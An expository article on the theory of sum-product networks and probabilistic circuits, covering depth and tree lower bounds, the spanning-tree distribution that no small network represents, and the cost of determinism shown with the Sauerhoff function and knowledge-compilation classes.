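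Bhargav, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved the strongest bound of this kind for monotone circuits in *Monotone Bounded-Depth Complexity of Homomorphism Polynomials*. In a small example of their functions, a firm has a director, ten managers and one assistant for each manager, and each of these 21 people wears one of ten colours. Each of the 20 reporting lines is a variable that records the colours of the two people it joins, so it has 100 possible values. The distribution is uniform over the consistent records, in which the director's ten lines all record the same colour for the director and each manager's two lines record the same colour for that manager.

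With product depth two, a network can sum over the director's colour, multiply over the managers, and sum over each manager's colour. This takes 3,211 nodes, including 2,000 inputs. With product depth one, each product treats the 20 lines independently. If a product allowed two colours for the director or for any manager, it would give positive probability to records in which two lines disagree. Each product must therefore fix the colours of the director and all ten managers, so the network needs 10¹¹ products.

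The general theorem uses taller trees, with about *n* people and *n* colours. A network of product depth Δ + 1 can compute the function in polynomial size, but every network of product depth Δ needs *n*^Ω(*n*^(1/Δ)) nodes. The theorem is about monotone circuits, but it also covers sum-product networks, because Martens and Medabalimi show that a monotone circuit for such a function is decomposable and smooth once its zero-weight parts are removed. Removing one level of products can therefore increase the size exponentially, a much larger gap than the 2014 theorem established.

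No function can have a much larger gap in size between its deep and shallow circuits. Bhargav and colleagues point out that a known construction flattens any polynomial-size monotone circuit of degree *n* to product depth Δ with at most *n*^O(*n*^(1/Δ)) nodes. For 1,000 variables, *n*^(1/Δ) is 1,000 at product depth one, about 32 at two, 10 at three and 2 at ten. At a product depth of around log₂ *n*, the exponent is a constant and flattening increases the size by only a polynomial factor.

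### Where extra depth stops helping

Martens and Medabalimi show that any network with *s* nodes, however deep, has an equivalent network with O(*s*³) nodes and depth O(log *n* · log *s*). Yin and Zhao reduce the depth to O(log *n*) for networks of polynomial size by allowing nodes to have many children.

The construction splits each calculation near its middle. For a node *v* whose scope has more than *m* and at most 2*m* variables, it finds the product nodes below *v* that have more than *m* variables but whose children have at most *m* each. Every monomial of *v* passes through exactly one of these products, since two would together need more than 2*m* variables. So *v* is a sum with one term for each such product, and each term multiplies three factors: the product's two children, and whatever the circuit multiplies the product by on the way up to *v*. Each factor has at most *m* variables.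 Repeating this on the factors takes about log₂ *n* rounds, each adding a few layers.

The chain network from the first section, with eight variables and *m* = 4, has two such products, one for each state of the chain. Each multiplies an input over one variable by the rest of the chain, which covers four variables, and the part above the product covers the other three. A chain over 1,000 variables has depth 1,998 as first built, while log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

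The increase in size is only polynomial, but it can still be large in practice, since the cube of a million is 10¹⁸. In general, the depth can't fall much further. In 1980, Shamir and Snir found a polynomial that has small monotone circuits, but none of polynomial size whose depth grows more slowly than log *n* (cited in Fournier, Limaye and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Optimal Depth-Reductions for Algebraic Formulas*).

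### Trees and shared graphs

A circuit is a *tree*, or formula, if no node has more than one parent. A tree's calculation can be written as a single expression, without naming intermediate results. Yin and Zhao observe that almost all algorithms that learn the structure of sum-product networks from data produce trees, which some then compress.

Without sharing, a circuit has to repeat a subcalculation everywhere its result is used. In the bus network, M₁ and M₂ both use A₁ and A₂, so a tree needs two copies of each. Unfolding the whole network into a tree increases its size from 13 nodes to 19, and unfolding the chain over *n* variables gives 6 · 2^(*n*−1) − 5 nodes. For 20 variables that is 3,145,723 nodes, compared with 115 in the shared network.

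Simple unfolding gives a larger tree than necessary. We can instead cut the chain in the middle, add over the two states it may be in at the cut, and multiply the two halves for each state. The tree then contains four chains of half the length, and repeating this gives a size that grows as *n*². With *w* states, each cut produces 2*w* half-length chains, and the size grows as *n*^(1 + log₂ *w*). If *w* grows in proportion to *n*, the exponent grows with log *n*. For 64 variables and 64 states, the formula gives 64⁷, or about 4.4 × 10¹².

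Yin and Zhao prove that every sum-product network of polynomial size over *n* variables has an equivalent tree with *n*^O(log *n*) nodes. They flatten the network to depth O(log *n*), then copy each node once for every parent. Copying multiplies the size by at most a polynomial factor per layer, and there are O(log *n*) layers. The smallest equivalent tree is therefore never exponentially larger than the network, though it can be much larger. For 1,000 variables, *n*^(log₂ *n*) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

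Martens and Medabalimi had already proved a matching lower bound. They give a function that a shared network can compute with O(*n*^(4/3)) nodes, but that a tree of any depth needs *n*^Ω(log *n*) nodes to compute. Together, the two theorems determine how much larger a tree must be in the worst case, up to the constant in the exponent.

In *On the Expressive Power of Tree-Structured Probabilistic Circuits*, Yin and Zhao write that it was unclear whether the 2014 function has a small shared network. They give a lower bound of their own, under which some distribution with a small circuit needs a tree of super-polynomial size if the tree's depth grows more slowly than log *n*. Their poster lists as open whether *n*^O(log *n*) is the best possible upper bound and whether the depth restriction can be removed. The 2014 theorem answers both questions, since its first half gives the small shared network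 and its second half has no depth restriction. The theorem adapts a result of Raz and Yehudayoff and relies on the small circuit having only non-negative weights. Raz and Yehudayoff's paper does not state this, but Martens and Medabalimi report that Raz confirmed it to them in private correspondence.

The 2024 lower bound also makes a different comparison, between shallow trees and deeper trees, so it shows nothing about sharing. Its hard distribution is the smooth version of F described above, which a deeper tree computes with 1,535 nodes for 256 variables. The bound relies on a proof by Fournier and colleagues that a monotone tree of product depth Δ needs 2^Ω(Δ · *n*^(1/2Δ)) leaves to compute F with all weights equal to 1. At product depth one, the exponent contains √*n*, as in the 2011 bound.

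Yin and Zhao also ask whether a deeper tree could be much smaller than the one they construct. Fournier and colleagues had already shown that any monotone tree with *s* leaves, however deep, has an equivalent of depth O(log *n*) and size polynomial in *s*, provided the terms added at each node all have the same degree, as they do in a sum-product network. Extra depth can therefore shrink a tree by at most a polynomial factor. For the 2014 function with 1,000 variables, and with the hidden constants set to 1, the shared network has 10,000 nodes and the smallest tree has about 10³⁰.

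## Is there an easily computed distribution that no small sum-product network can represent?

The lower bounds in the previous section apply to networks that are shallow or cannot reuse results. Without those limits, it is still easy to find distributions that need huge networks if their marginals can be hard to compute. For example, a small network for the uniform distribution over the solutions of a logical formula would let us count the solutions quickly, which is #P-hard in general. Martens and Medabalimi consider this a weak objection to sum-product networks, because no model is likely to learn a distribution with intractable marginals. They asked instead whether a distribution can have marginals that are easy to compute and still need an enormous network.

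Poon and Domingos asked for the broadest class of models whose probabilities can be summed efficiently, and their work encouraged speculation that sum-product networks were that class. Martens and Medabalimi disproved this with a distribution over spanning trees, without relying on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

### Random spanning trees

A set of roads that connects *m* towns without forming any loops is called a *spanning tree*, and it always has *m* − 1 roads. There are *n* = *m*(*m* − 1)/2 possible roads, one for each pair of towns, and together they form the *complete graph*. The distribution has one yes/no variable for each possible road. It gives the same probability to every spanning tree and zero to every other set of roads.

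With four towns A, B, C and D, there are six possible roads and 64 sets of roads. Twenty of these sets have three roads. Four of the twenty are triangles that leave one town unconnected, and the other 16 are spanning trees, so each tree has probability 1/16. Cayley's formula gives the number of spanning trees on *m* towns as *m*^(*m*−2). For 20 towns, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ trees over 190 variables.

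Sampling from the distribution is simple. We start in a random town and keep moving to a town picked at random from all *m*, building a road from the previous town whenever we reach one for the first time. Once we have visited every town, the roads form a spanning tree, and David Aldous proved in 1990 that every tree is equally likely. Martens and Medabalimi also show that other models of modest size, such as deep Boltzmann machines (a type of neural network), can approximate the distribution as closely as we like.

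### Marginals from one determinant

To find a marginal, we count the spanning trees that agree with a partial observation. The *matrix-tree theorem* does this with a single determinant. The matrix has a row and a column for each town. Each diagonal entry is the number of roads at that town, and every other entry is minus the number of roads between the two towns. If we delete one row and the matching column, the determinant of what remains is the number of spanning trees. For four towns, the remaining matrix has 3s on the diagonal and −1s elsewhere, and its determinant is 16.

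Suppose we observe that road AB is present and road CD is absent. We merge A and B into one town, since they are connected, and remove CD. The merged town has two possible roads to C and two to D. After we delete the merged town's row and column, the matrix has 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its determinant is 4. The probability of the observation is 4/16, or 0.25. The same steps work for any observation, except that the probability is zero if the roads observed to be present contain a loop.

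Martens and Medabalimi calculate that this takes O(*n*^1.19) time for *n* possible roads, using fast matrix multiplication. Even ordinary elimination needs only about 330 million multiplications for 1,000 towns, which have 499,500 possible roads. *On the Relationship Between Probabilistic Circuits and Determinantal Point Processes* (2020) points out that the distribution belongs to a standard family of tractable models whose probabilities are determinants.

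Calculating a determinant involves subtraction, which a sum-product network cannot do. Circuits that can subtract need only polynomial size for spanning trees. *Subtraction-Free Complexity, Cluster Transformations, and Spanning Trees* (Fomin, Grigoriev and Koshevoy, 2013) proves that the same is true of circuits that can divide but not subtract.

### Why no small network exists

Suppose a sum-product network with *s* nodes represents the distribution. As described earlier, its output is then a sum of at most *s*² products *g* × *h*. Both *g* and *h* are non-negative, and they depend on separate sets of variables, each containing at least a third of the total. For each product, we colour a road red if *g* depends on it and blue if *h* does.

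Since no term is negative, each product must be zero on every set of roads that is not a spanning tree. Martens and Medabalimi compare the two factors to a pair of voters. One voter, Alice, sees only the red roads, and the other, Bob, sees only the blue ones. They cannot talk to each other, and the product is positive only if both vote yes, so they must never both vote yes on a set of roads that contains a loop.

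Suppose the roads AB and AC between three towns A, B and C are red, and BC is blue. If Alice accepts some set of red roads that includes AB and AC, and Bob accepts some set of blue roads that includes BC, then both will vote yes on the combined set, although it contains a triangle. So either Alice rejects every set that includes both AB and AC, or Bob rejects every set that includes BC. Every triangle with two colours restricts one of them in this way.

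For example, with four towns we can colour the three roads from A red and the other three blue. Each of the three triangles that include A then has two red roads and one blue road. If Alice accepts any single red road and Bob accepts any two blue roads, their product covers nine of the 16 trees. A second product can cover the tree made of the three red roads. The remaining six trees have two red roads and one blue road. No product with this colouring covers more than two of them, so they need three more products, which makes five in all.

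The number of restrictions grows with the number of towns. To count them, Martens and Medabalimi use the known result that *e* roads contain at most (√2/3)*e*^(3/2) triangles. Each colour has between a third and two thirds of the roads, so at most 0.74*m*³/6 triangles have a single colour. With 20 or more towns, there are at least 0.84*m*³/6 triangles in total, so at least *m*³/60 of them, more than a tenth, have two colours.

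To find what share of the trees can satisfy all these restrictions, the proof divides the random visits described above into groups of three. If Alice rejects AB together with AC, then visiting B, A and C in that order, with A and C both new, builds both roads and gives a tree that the product does not cover. Visiting C, A and B does the same if A and B are new. If Bob rejects BC, the orders B, C, A and A, C, B break his restriction in the same way. Each two-coloured triangle therefore rules out at least two of the *m*³ possible results of three visits, and together the triangles rule out at least one result in 30.

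This share falls as we visit more towns, because we build a road only when we reach a new town. But it stays above 1/60 for the first *m*/360 groups. A random tree therefore satisfies all the restrictions with probability at most (59/60)^(*m*/360), which is less than 2^(−*m*/15120).

Each product covers at most that fraction of the trees, so covering them all takes at least 2^(*m*/15120) products. The network has at most *s*² products, so *s* is at least 2^(*m*/30240). This holds for networks of any depth.

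The theorem also covers networks that only approach the distribution. Martens and Medabalimi prove that if the outputs of a sequence of networks, each with at most *s* nodes, converge to the distribution, then the distribution itself is a sum of at most *s*² products of the same kind, so the bound on *s* still applies. Networks smaller than the bound therefore can't approximate the distribution arbitrarily well, but the theorem doesn't give a minimum error.

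### The bound at real sizes

The bound 2^(*m*/30240) grows very slowly at first because the constant in its exponent is so small. It is only 2 at 30,240 towns and reaches one million at about 603,000 towns. With that many towns, the distribution has about 182 billion variables, and any network needs at least one input for each. The theorem improves on this trivial bound only above about 1.19 million towns.

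There may be no small networks for smaller numbers of towns either. One way to build a network is to take each set of towns and each choice of a starting town in the set, and compute the trees on that set by splitting off one branch at a time. This network has about *m* × 3^(*m*−1)/2 product nodes, or about 12 billion for 20 towns, while the determinant takes only a few thousand arithmetic steps. The theorem does not rule out a much smaller network at this size.

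The constant also seems far weaker than it could be. Suppose the blue roads are all the roads among *k* of the *m* towns, and the rest are red. One product can then cover every tree that connects those *k* towns using only blue roads, which is a fraction (*k*/*m*)^(*k*−1) of all trees. For four towns and *k* = 3, this is the 9/16 found above. For 64 towns, the largest *k* that leaves at least a third of the roads red is 52, and the product covers about one tree in 40,000. The general argument guarantees only that no product covers more than 99.7% of them. Some other product might cover far more than one in 40,000, but Martens and Medabalimi expect a tighter analysis to improve the constant substantially.

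### Sharper bounds for rooted trees

A much better constant was already available for a closely related distribution. In 1982, Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved an exponential lower bound for monotone circuits that sum over all spanning trees made of directed roads. One town is the root, and each other town has a variable for its *parent*, the next town on the way to the root. Each spanning tree gives exactly one set of parents, so there are still *m*^(*m*−2) trees, but *m* − 1 variables with many possible values replace the roughly *m*²/2 yes/no variables.

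For these trees, it is enough to consider loops of two towns. Suppose *g* chooses the parents of one group of towns and *h* chooses the parents of the rest. If *g* allows town *i* to have parent *j*, and *h* allows *j* to have parent *i*, the product allows a loop between them. So for every pair of towns in different groups, the product must exclude at least one of these two choices.

With 64 towns, 63 of them each choose among 63 possible parents, for a total of 3,969 choices. If the groups have 21 and 42 towns, there are 882 pairs across the groups, so at most 3,087 choices remain, or 49 per town on average. The product therefore covers at most 49⁶³ of the 64⁶² trees, about one in 317,000. A more even split removes more choices, so every balanced product covers at most this fraction. A network whose products each have two children therefore needs at least 317,000 nodes.

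Jukna and Seiwert explain in *Greedy Can Beat Pure Dynamic Programming* that, by Jerrum and Snir's count, one gate can account for at most (3*m*/4)^(*m*−1) trees, where *m* is the number of towns. This gives a lower bound of (4/3)^(*m*−1)/*m* multiplications, which passes one million at 64 towns.

| Towns (*m*) | Possible roads | Bound for roads without direction, 2^(*m*/30240) | Bound for rooted trees, (4/3)^(*m*−1)/*m* |
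|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1.0005 | 12 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 1.001 | 1.2 million |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1.002 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 30,240 | 457 million | 2 | about 10^3,773 |
| 603,000 | 182 billion | 1 million | about 10^75,332 |

The last column does not apply to the original distribution, because the argument treats "*i* has parent *j*" and "*j* has parent *i*" as different choices, while in the original distribution a single variable records the road between *i* and *j*. Jukna and Seiwert therefore found a separate argument for undirected roads, which gives a bound of 2^Ω(√*m*). For large enough *m*, Martens and Medabalimi's bound is higher, because its exponent grows in proportion to *m*. Their bound also applies to the monotone circuits that Jukna and Seiwert study, since we can turn such a circuit into a sum-product network by adding inputs for absent roads, with at most a polynomial increase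 in size.

Jukna and Seiwert studied the problem of finding the cheapest spanning tree. Kruskal's algorithm solves it in O(*m*² log *m*) steps by considering the roads from cheapest to most expensive and building each one that does not complete a loop. A pure dynamic programming algorithm instead combines the costs of partial solutions, using only addition and minimum (or maximum). It has the same form as a monotone circuit, with minimum in place of addition and addition in place of multiplication, and the lower bound carries over. Any such algorithm therefore needs exponentially many steps to find the cheapest spanning tree.

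### Harder still, and harder to avoid

The bounds above are exponential in the number of towns *m*, but the complete graph has about *m*²/2 possible roads. In terms of the number of yes/no variables *n*, Martens and Medabalimi's bound is therefore 2^Ω(√*n*). Chattopadhyay, Datta and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Complexity of Spanning Tree Polynomial Re-visited*, removed the square root for rooted trees by using far fewer roads. They start from an *expander*, a graph in which every town has the same fixed number of roads but every large group of towns has many roads to the rest. Each town then has a fixed number of possible parents, so the number of variables is proportional to the number of towns, and the bound is 2^Ω(*n*).

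The proof is short. In an expander, many roads join any two large groups of towns, and each of those roads removes at least one choice of parent from the product, as in the 64-town example. The constants are again impractical. With the values suggested in the proof, the last step needs about 10⁸ roads at each town, so the theorem applies only to graphs with more than 10⁸ towns.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' second result covers distributions in which every assignment has positive probability. The rectangle method gives no bound for these because it relies on assignments with probability zero. They let every town except the root choose any town as its parent, including itself. If all the choices are independent and uniform, a network with a single product node represents the distribution. One in *m* of these combinations is a spanning tree. They then raise the weight of each tree from 1 to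 1 + ε and leave the other weights at 1. They prove that monotone circuits for the new weights need 2^Ω(*m*) size, even if ε is as small as 2^(−η*m*) for some constant η > 0.

The proof replaces the test for zeros with *discrepancy*, a measure of how unevenly a rectangle can divide between trees and other combinations. If every rectangle contains nearly equal shares of both, under a suitable weighting of the combinations, a single product can give the trees only a tiny advantage, and it takes exponentially many products for these advantages to add up to ε.

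The hard distribution is very close to an easy one, since ignoring the extra weight changes the probability of any event by at most ε/*m*. Although an exact network must be exponentially large, a network with one product node has an error too small to detect from a realistic amount of data.

### Simpler examples and wider classes

Martens and Medabalimi call their distribution somewhat complicated and ask whether a simpler one would do. A polynomial in *Negations are powerful even in small depth* (Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) provides one. Suppose a host can invite any subset of *N* people. The probability of each guest list is proportional to its weight, (*p* − 1)², where *p* is the number of pairs of friends on the list. A list with no pairs of friends has weight 1, a list with one pair has weight 0, and a list with four pairs has weight 9.

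We can compute the marginals by multiplying out the square. If there are 100 people and 300 friendships, *p*² is a sum of 90,000 terms, and each term equals 1 when certain people (at most four) are all on the list. The number of guest lists that include those people and agree with the observation is zero or a power of two, so we can add up all the terms quickly. Yet Cavalar and colleagues prove that if the friendships form a suitable expander, every monotone circuit for these weights has 2^Ω(*N*) size, including every sum-product network for the distribution. The easy calculation again uses subtraction, this time in the −1 inside the square.

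A wider class of circuits may use negative numbers and calculate determinants, so it includes small circuits for spanning trees. Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* that even this class has no small circuits for some distributions over yes/no variables whose marginals are easy to compute. The result assumes that not every #P problem has a fast algorithm, an assumption that would follow from P ≠ NP.

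Their proof uses the fact that these circuits can also quickly compute the total probability of all assignments with exactly *k* ones. We can get this total by multiplying the weight of every 1 by a number *z*, running the circuit for *n* + 1 different values of *z*, and solving for the total at each *k*. Broadrick and colleagues found a function whose marginals are easy to compute but for which this total is #P-hard. A small circuit of the wider class for that function would therefore give a fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem.

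They also found that the wider class is complete for marginal queries with *virtual evidence*, where the observations are uncertain, such as a sensor report that favors rain over no rain by three to one. If a fast algorithm that calculates with exact real numbers can answer all such queries for a function, then the function has small circuits in the wider class. This partly answers Poon and Domingos's question about the broadest tractable class, but which class is broadest depends on which queries we want to be easy.

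### Are natural distributions like this?

Martens and Medabalimi end by asking whether the limitation should worry us, or whether the "natural" distributions that people want to model are fundamentally different. The spanning-tree distribution is hard because one rule, that there are no loops, constrains all the roads together. No matter how we divide the roads into two groups with at least a third of them in each, more than a tenth of all triangles have roads in both. By contrast, we can cut a chain like the one in the first section in the middle, and only one link crosses the cut. We can't tell from these two cases whether a distribution over medical records or photographs is more like the spanning-tree distribution or the chain.

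The spanning-tree example shows that a distribution can have a short description but no small sum-product network. In this example, every set of roads that connects all the towns without a loop is equally likely. A short program can sample from this distribution or calculate any of its marginals exactly, but the smallest sum-product network for it grows exponentially with the number of towns.

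## What does determinism cost?

Some distributions have small sum-product networks, but every deterministic network for them is exponentially large. A deterministic circuit can reach each assignment by only one route, while other circuits may use several. The spanning-tree distribution needs an exponentially large network whether or not the network is deterministic.

### What determinism makes easy

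The formula "it rains or the road is wet" is an OR gate with two inputs, and three of the four assignments satisfy it. To count them in one pass, we add the inputs' counts at OR gates and multiply them at AND gates. Two assignments have rain and two have a wet road, so the pass returns 2 + 2 = 4. It counts the assignment with both twice. If we rewrite the formula as "it rains, or it doesn't rain and the road is wet", the two inputs can never be true together, and the pass returns 2 + 1 = 3.

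Every OR gate in a d-DNNF behaves like the rewritten one, so a single pass counts the satisfying assignments of the whole formula. Amarilli, Capelli and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters*, point out that without determinism, one can still check in linear time whether a DNNF has a satisfying assignment, but not how many it has. Counting them is #P-hard, even when the DNNF is just an OR of ANDs in which no AND contains both a variable and its negation.

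Determinism makes the most probable assignment easy to find in a probabilistic circuit, as we saw with the bus network. Choi and Darwiche explain this using certificates. In a deterministic circuit, each assignment with positive probability has exactly one certificate whose weights are all non-zero, and the product of those weights is the assignment's probability. The certificate with the largest product therefore gives the most probable assignment.

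Decomposability is easy to check, but Amarilli and colleagues note that checking whether an OR gate is deterministic is coNP-complete, so a fast general method almost certainly does not exist. One way to make determinism easy to check is to allow only OR gates of the form "(*x* and *A*) or (not *x* and *B*)", where the variable *x* decides which child can be true. These circuits are called *decision-DNNFs*. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) observes that they include ordered binary decision diagrams, which test the variables one at a time in a fixed order. However, some functions have small d-DNNFs but only exponentially large decision-DNNFs.

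### A row test or a column test

The standard example of a function with a small DNNF but no small d-DNNF comes from *Approximation of Boolean Functions by Combinatorial Rectangles* (Sauerhoff, 2000). Its input is an *n* × *n* matrix of bits. The matrix passes the *row test* if the number of 1s is divisible by 3 in an odd number of rows, where a row with no 1s counts as divisible. The *column test* is the same for columns. The *Sauerhoff function* is true if the matrix passes at least one test.

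| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | 1s in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **1s in the column** | 1 | 2 | 2 | |

In this matrix, only the first row has a count divisible by 3. Since one is odd, the matrix passes the row test. No column has a count divisible by 3, and zero is even, so the matrix fails the column test. The function is true for this matrix.

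Each test alone has a small circuit. If we read the matrix row by row, we need to remember only the current row's count modulo 3 and whether the number of divisible rows so far is odd or even, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 states. A circuit can have one decision gate for each state at each bit. Each decision gate takes three two-input gates, so 18*n*² gates are enough for the row test. Every AND gate joins one bit to a part of the circuit that depends only on later bits, so the circuit is decomposable. The same number of gates is enough for the column test if we read the bits in column order.

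One more OR gate joins the two circuits into a DNNF. Including the inputs, it has at most 38*n*² + 1 nodes, or 15,201 for a 20 × 20 matrix. Bova and colleagues use this construction to show that the function has a DNNF of size O(*n*²).

Only the last OR gate is not deterministic. Sauerhoff proves that, up to an exponentially small error, a quarter of all matrices pass both tests, a quarter pass only the row test, a quarter pass only the column test and a quarter fail both. A counting pass through the DNNF would therefore add a half to a half and count nearly all matrices as satisfying the function, when only about three quarters do.

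We could make the gate deterministic by changing its second child to "fails the row test and passes the column test", but then we have to run both tests in the same pass. If we read row by row, we have to remember a remainder for every column, which gives 3ⁿ combinations, or about 3.5 billion for *n* = 20. The construction takes 2^O(*n*) nodes.

Bova and colleagues proved that every d-DNNF for the function needs 2^Ω(*n*) nodes, so this approach is the best possible up to the constant in the exponent. Since *n* is the side of the matrix and the function has *N* = *n*² variables, the bound is 2^Ω(√*N*) in the number of variables. Earlier proofs that DNNFs can be much smaller than d-DNNFs assumed that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, which is unproved and stronger than P ≠ NP.

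### Why a deterministic circuit cannot be small

A small d-DNNF would give a small cover of the function by disjoint balanced rectangles. To see why no such cover exists, suppose a partition splits the bits between Alice and Bob. Sauerhoff calls a row *mixed* if each player holds at least two of its bits. Two bits can add 0, 1 or 2 to the row's count, so each player can change the remainder to any value, whatever the other does.

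If the two parts are equal in size, then for large *n* at least 70% of the rows or at least 70% of the columns are mixed. A balanced partition may also give one player a third of the bits and the other two thirds, and the same calculation then gives about 57%. Bova and colleagues confirm that the argument also holds for these partitions.

Sauerhoff shows that if many rows are mixed under a partition, any rectangle with that partition contains almost equal numbers of matrices that pass and fail the row test. This holds separately among the matrices that pass the column test and among those that fail it. In each case, the two counts differ by at most an exponentially small fraction of all matrices.

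A rectangle inside the function contains no matrix that fails both tests. By the balance just described, it can then contain almost none that pass only the row test. Almost all its matrices therefore pass the column test, and about half of them pass the row test as well. For a partition with many mixed columns, the roles of the two tests are reversed. If the whole cover had only a few rectangles, they would have to share out the matrices like this:

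| Matrices that pass | Share of all matrices | Rectangles with mixed rows | Rectangles with mixed columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the row test | 1/4 | almost none | 1/4 |
| Only the column test | 1/4 | 1/4 | almost none |
| Both tests | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The last row is impossible for disjoint rectangles, because half of all matrices would have to pass both tests and only a quarter do. Overlapping rectangles can cover those matrices twice, as the small DNNF does. A disjoint cover can avoid the contradiction only if the exponentially small errors add up to a constant fraction of all matrices, so it needs exponentially many rectangles.

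With the constants in Sauerhoff's lemmas, this argument gives a lower bound of roughly 2^(*n*/28)/16 rectangles. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a d-DNNF therefore needs more than 3 billion gates, while the DNNF has at most about 38 million nodes. For a 20 × 20 matrix, the bound is below one.

The bound applies to computing the function exactly. A circuit that always outputs "true" is correct for three quarters of all matrices. However, *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation* (2020) proves that for some other functions, even a non-trivial approximation needs an exponentially large d-DNNF.

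### Summing out a hidden variable

Choi and Darwiche extended the result to probabilistic circuits. Suppose we toss a coin and pick a random matrix that passes the row test if it lands heads, or the column test if it lands tails. A sum-product network for this distribution needs only the two test circuits, with sums and products as gates, and a sum node on top. The matrices with nonzero probability are exactly those on which the Sauerhoff function is 1. Any deterministic network for the distribution would therefore translate into a d-DNNF of the same size for the Sauerhoff function, so it needs 2^Ω(*n*) nodes.

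Suppose we also record the result of the coin as a variable *Z*. The root's two children then contain different indicators of *Z*, so at most one child is non-zero, and the small network is deterministic. Oztok and Darwiche (2017) make the same point in *On Compiling DNNFs without Determinism* about the logical function "(*Z* and row test) or (not *Z* and column test)", which has a d-DNNF of polynomial size. If we *forget* *Z*, that is, ask only whether some value of *Z* makes the function true, we get the Sauerhoff function. So forgetting a single variable can turn a function with a small d-DNNF into one whose d-DNNFs are all exponentially large. Previously, researchers could show that forgetting was hard for d-DNNFs only by assuming P ≠ NP.

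Statistical models often contain hidden variables, such as the illness behind a set of symptoms or the topic of a document. To sum out a hidden variable in a circuit, we set its indicators to 1. The product nodes still have children with disjoint scopes, so the circuit stays decomposable. But if a sum node was deterministic only because its children contained different indicators of that variable, it may no longer be deterministic, since those indicators are now all 1.

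The 13-node bus network from the first section can arise in this way. Its two root weights can be read as the probabilities of a wet season and a dry season, and the weights 0.75 and 0.25 as the probability that a drain is blocked in each season. Adding four indicators, one for each season and one for each state of the drain, to the matching products gives a deterministic network with 17 nodes and five variables. Setting the four indicators to 1 gives the original network over rain, road and bus.

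A general construction of this kind exists for all sum-product networks. But Choi and Darwiche warn that the enlarged network represents a different distribution, so its most probable assignment does not always reveal that of the original. In the first section's example of a non-deterministic sum node, the most probable assignment that includes the hidden choice has rain, although "no rain" is more probable in the original distribution.

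The difficulty already arises with a single hidden variable. In a *naive Bayes* model, one variable, such as an illness, influences all the others, such as symptoms, which are otherwise independent. The model has a small deterministic circuit. Summing out the illness leaves a single sum over products of one-variable inputs. Finding the most probable set of symptoms in this model is NP-complete, which implies Choi and Darwiche's hardness result for sum-product networks from the first section.

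Sum-product networks make marginals easy to compute but not the most probable assignment, even though marginals are the harder problem for graphical models in general. Choi and Darwiche explain that the hard computation happens when someone builds the circuit. They prove that any algorithm that can compile every graphical model into a decomposable and smooth circuit can also find the most probable assignment with only polynomial extra work, by compiling a suitably modified model. This helps when the circuit came from a known model, although each query needs a new compilation. If the circuit was learned from data, there is no model to modify, and they conclude that learning a non-deterministic circuit should bring some other benefit, such as a smaller circuit or a better fit.

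Non-deterministic circuits also need new weights. When a program compiles a Bayesian network into a deterministic circuit, the weights are the probabilities in the network, so the program only has to find a structure. Choi and Darwiche prove that this can fail without determinism. If a decomposable and smooth circuit has no useless nodes, uses only the constants 0 and 1, and computes a function whose values are all 0 or 1, then it must be deterministic. For example, adding the outputs of the two test circuits gives 2 instead of 1 for a matrix that passes both tests.

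For the Sauerhoff function, no other choice of weights can correct this in a small network. The balance argument also applies to the products *g* × *h* into which any sum-product network decomposes. Each product gives nearly the same total weight to the matrices that pass both tests as to those that pass only one, so a small network must give the matrices that pass both about half of the probability. Their share is exactly half in the coin-toss distribution, apart from the exponentially small error, but only a third in the uniform distribution over all matrices that satisfy the function. Any sum-product network for the uniform distribution therefore has exponentially many nodes, even without determinism.

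Forgetting variables and making the result deterministic enlarges a circuit less when the circuit is narrow. *Knowledge Compilation, Width and Quantification* (2018) studies structured DNNFs, whose AND gates all follow one variable tree, and measures their *width*, roughly the number of gates at any one point of the tree. It gives an algorithm that forgets any set of variables from a circuit of width *w* and makes the result deterministic, in time 2^O(*w*) multiplied by the circuit's size. The new width is at most 2^*w*, so a circuit of width 10 ends up with width at most 1,024, however many variables it has.

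*Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (Vinall-Smeeth, 2024) shows that, without a limit on width, forgetting one variable from a structured d-DNNF of size *s* can require a new one of size about *s*^(log *s*), ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. This grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential, and the paper leaves open whether the true gap is exponential. For d-DNNFs without a variable tree, Darwiche and Marquis asked in 2002 whether a function with a small d-DNNF always has a small d-DNNF for its negation, and the paper lists this question as unsolved.

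### The map of eight classes

de Colnet and Mengel worked out how the main restrictions compare when we combine them. They consider monotone circuits that may or may not be smooth and may or may not be deterministic. Each circuit is also either decomposable or only *weakly decomposable*. In a weakly decomposable circuit, the children of a product node may share a variable *x*, as long as only *x* or only "not *x*" appears below that node. These choices give eight classes.

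The separations come from logical circuits. Suppose a function has a small DNNF but no small d-DNNF. Replacing the gates of the DNNF with sums and products gives a small arithmetic circuit whose support is that function. Any deterministic arithmetic circuit that computes the same values has the same support, so it translates back into a d-DNNF and must therefore be large. The same steps work for any pair of classes.

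De Colnet and Mengel also state the converse, that one class of arithmetic circuits is at least as succinct as another whenever the same holds for the logical classes. Vinall-Smeeth points out that the converse is false. The support shows only which values are non-zero. It is therefore trivial for the previous section's distribution with slightly heavier spanning trees, even though every sum-product network for that distribution is exponentially large. The succinctness map still holds, because direct conversions of arithmetic circuits establish which classes are equally succinct.

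The eight classes fall into four groups. Within a group, we can convert a circuit from one class to another with at most a polynomial increase in size.

| Group | Classes in the group | Can be exponentially smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| A | Weakly decomposable | B, C and D |
| B | Decomposable; decomposable and smooth; weakly decomposable and smooth | C and D |
| C | Weakly decomposable and deterministic | B and D |
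| D | Decomposable and deterministic; the same with smoothness; weakly decomposable, deterministic and smooth | none |

Sum-product networks belong to group B, and the circuits that Darwiche compiled from Bayesian networks belong to group D.

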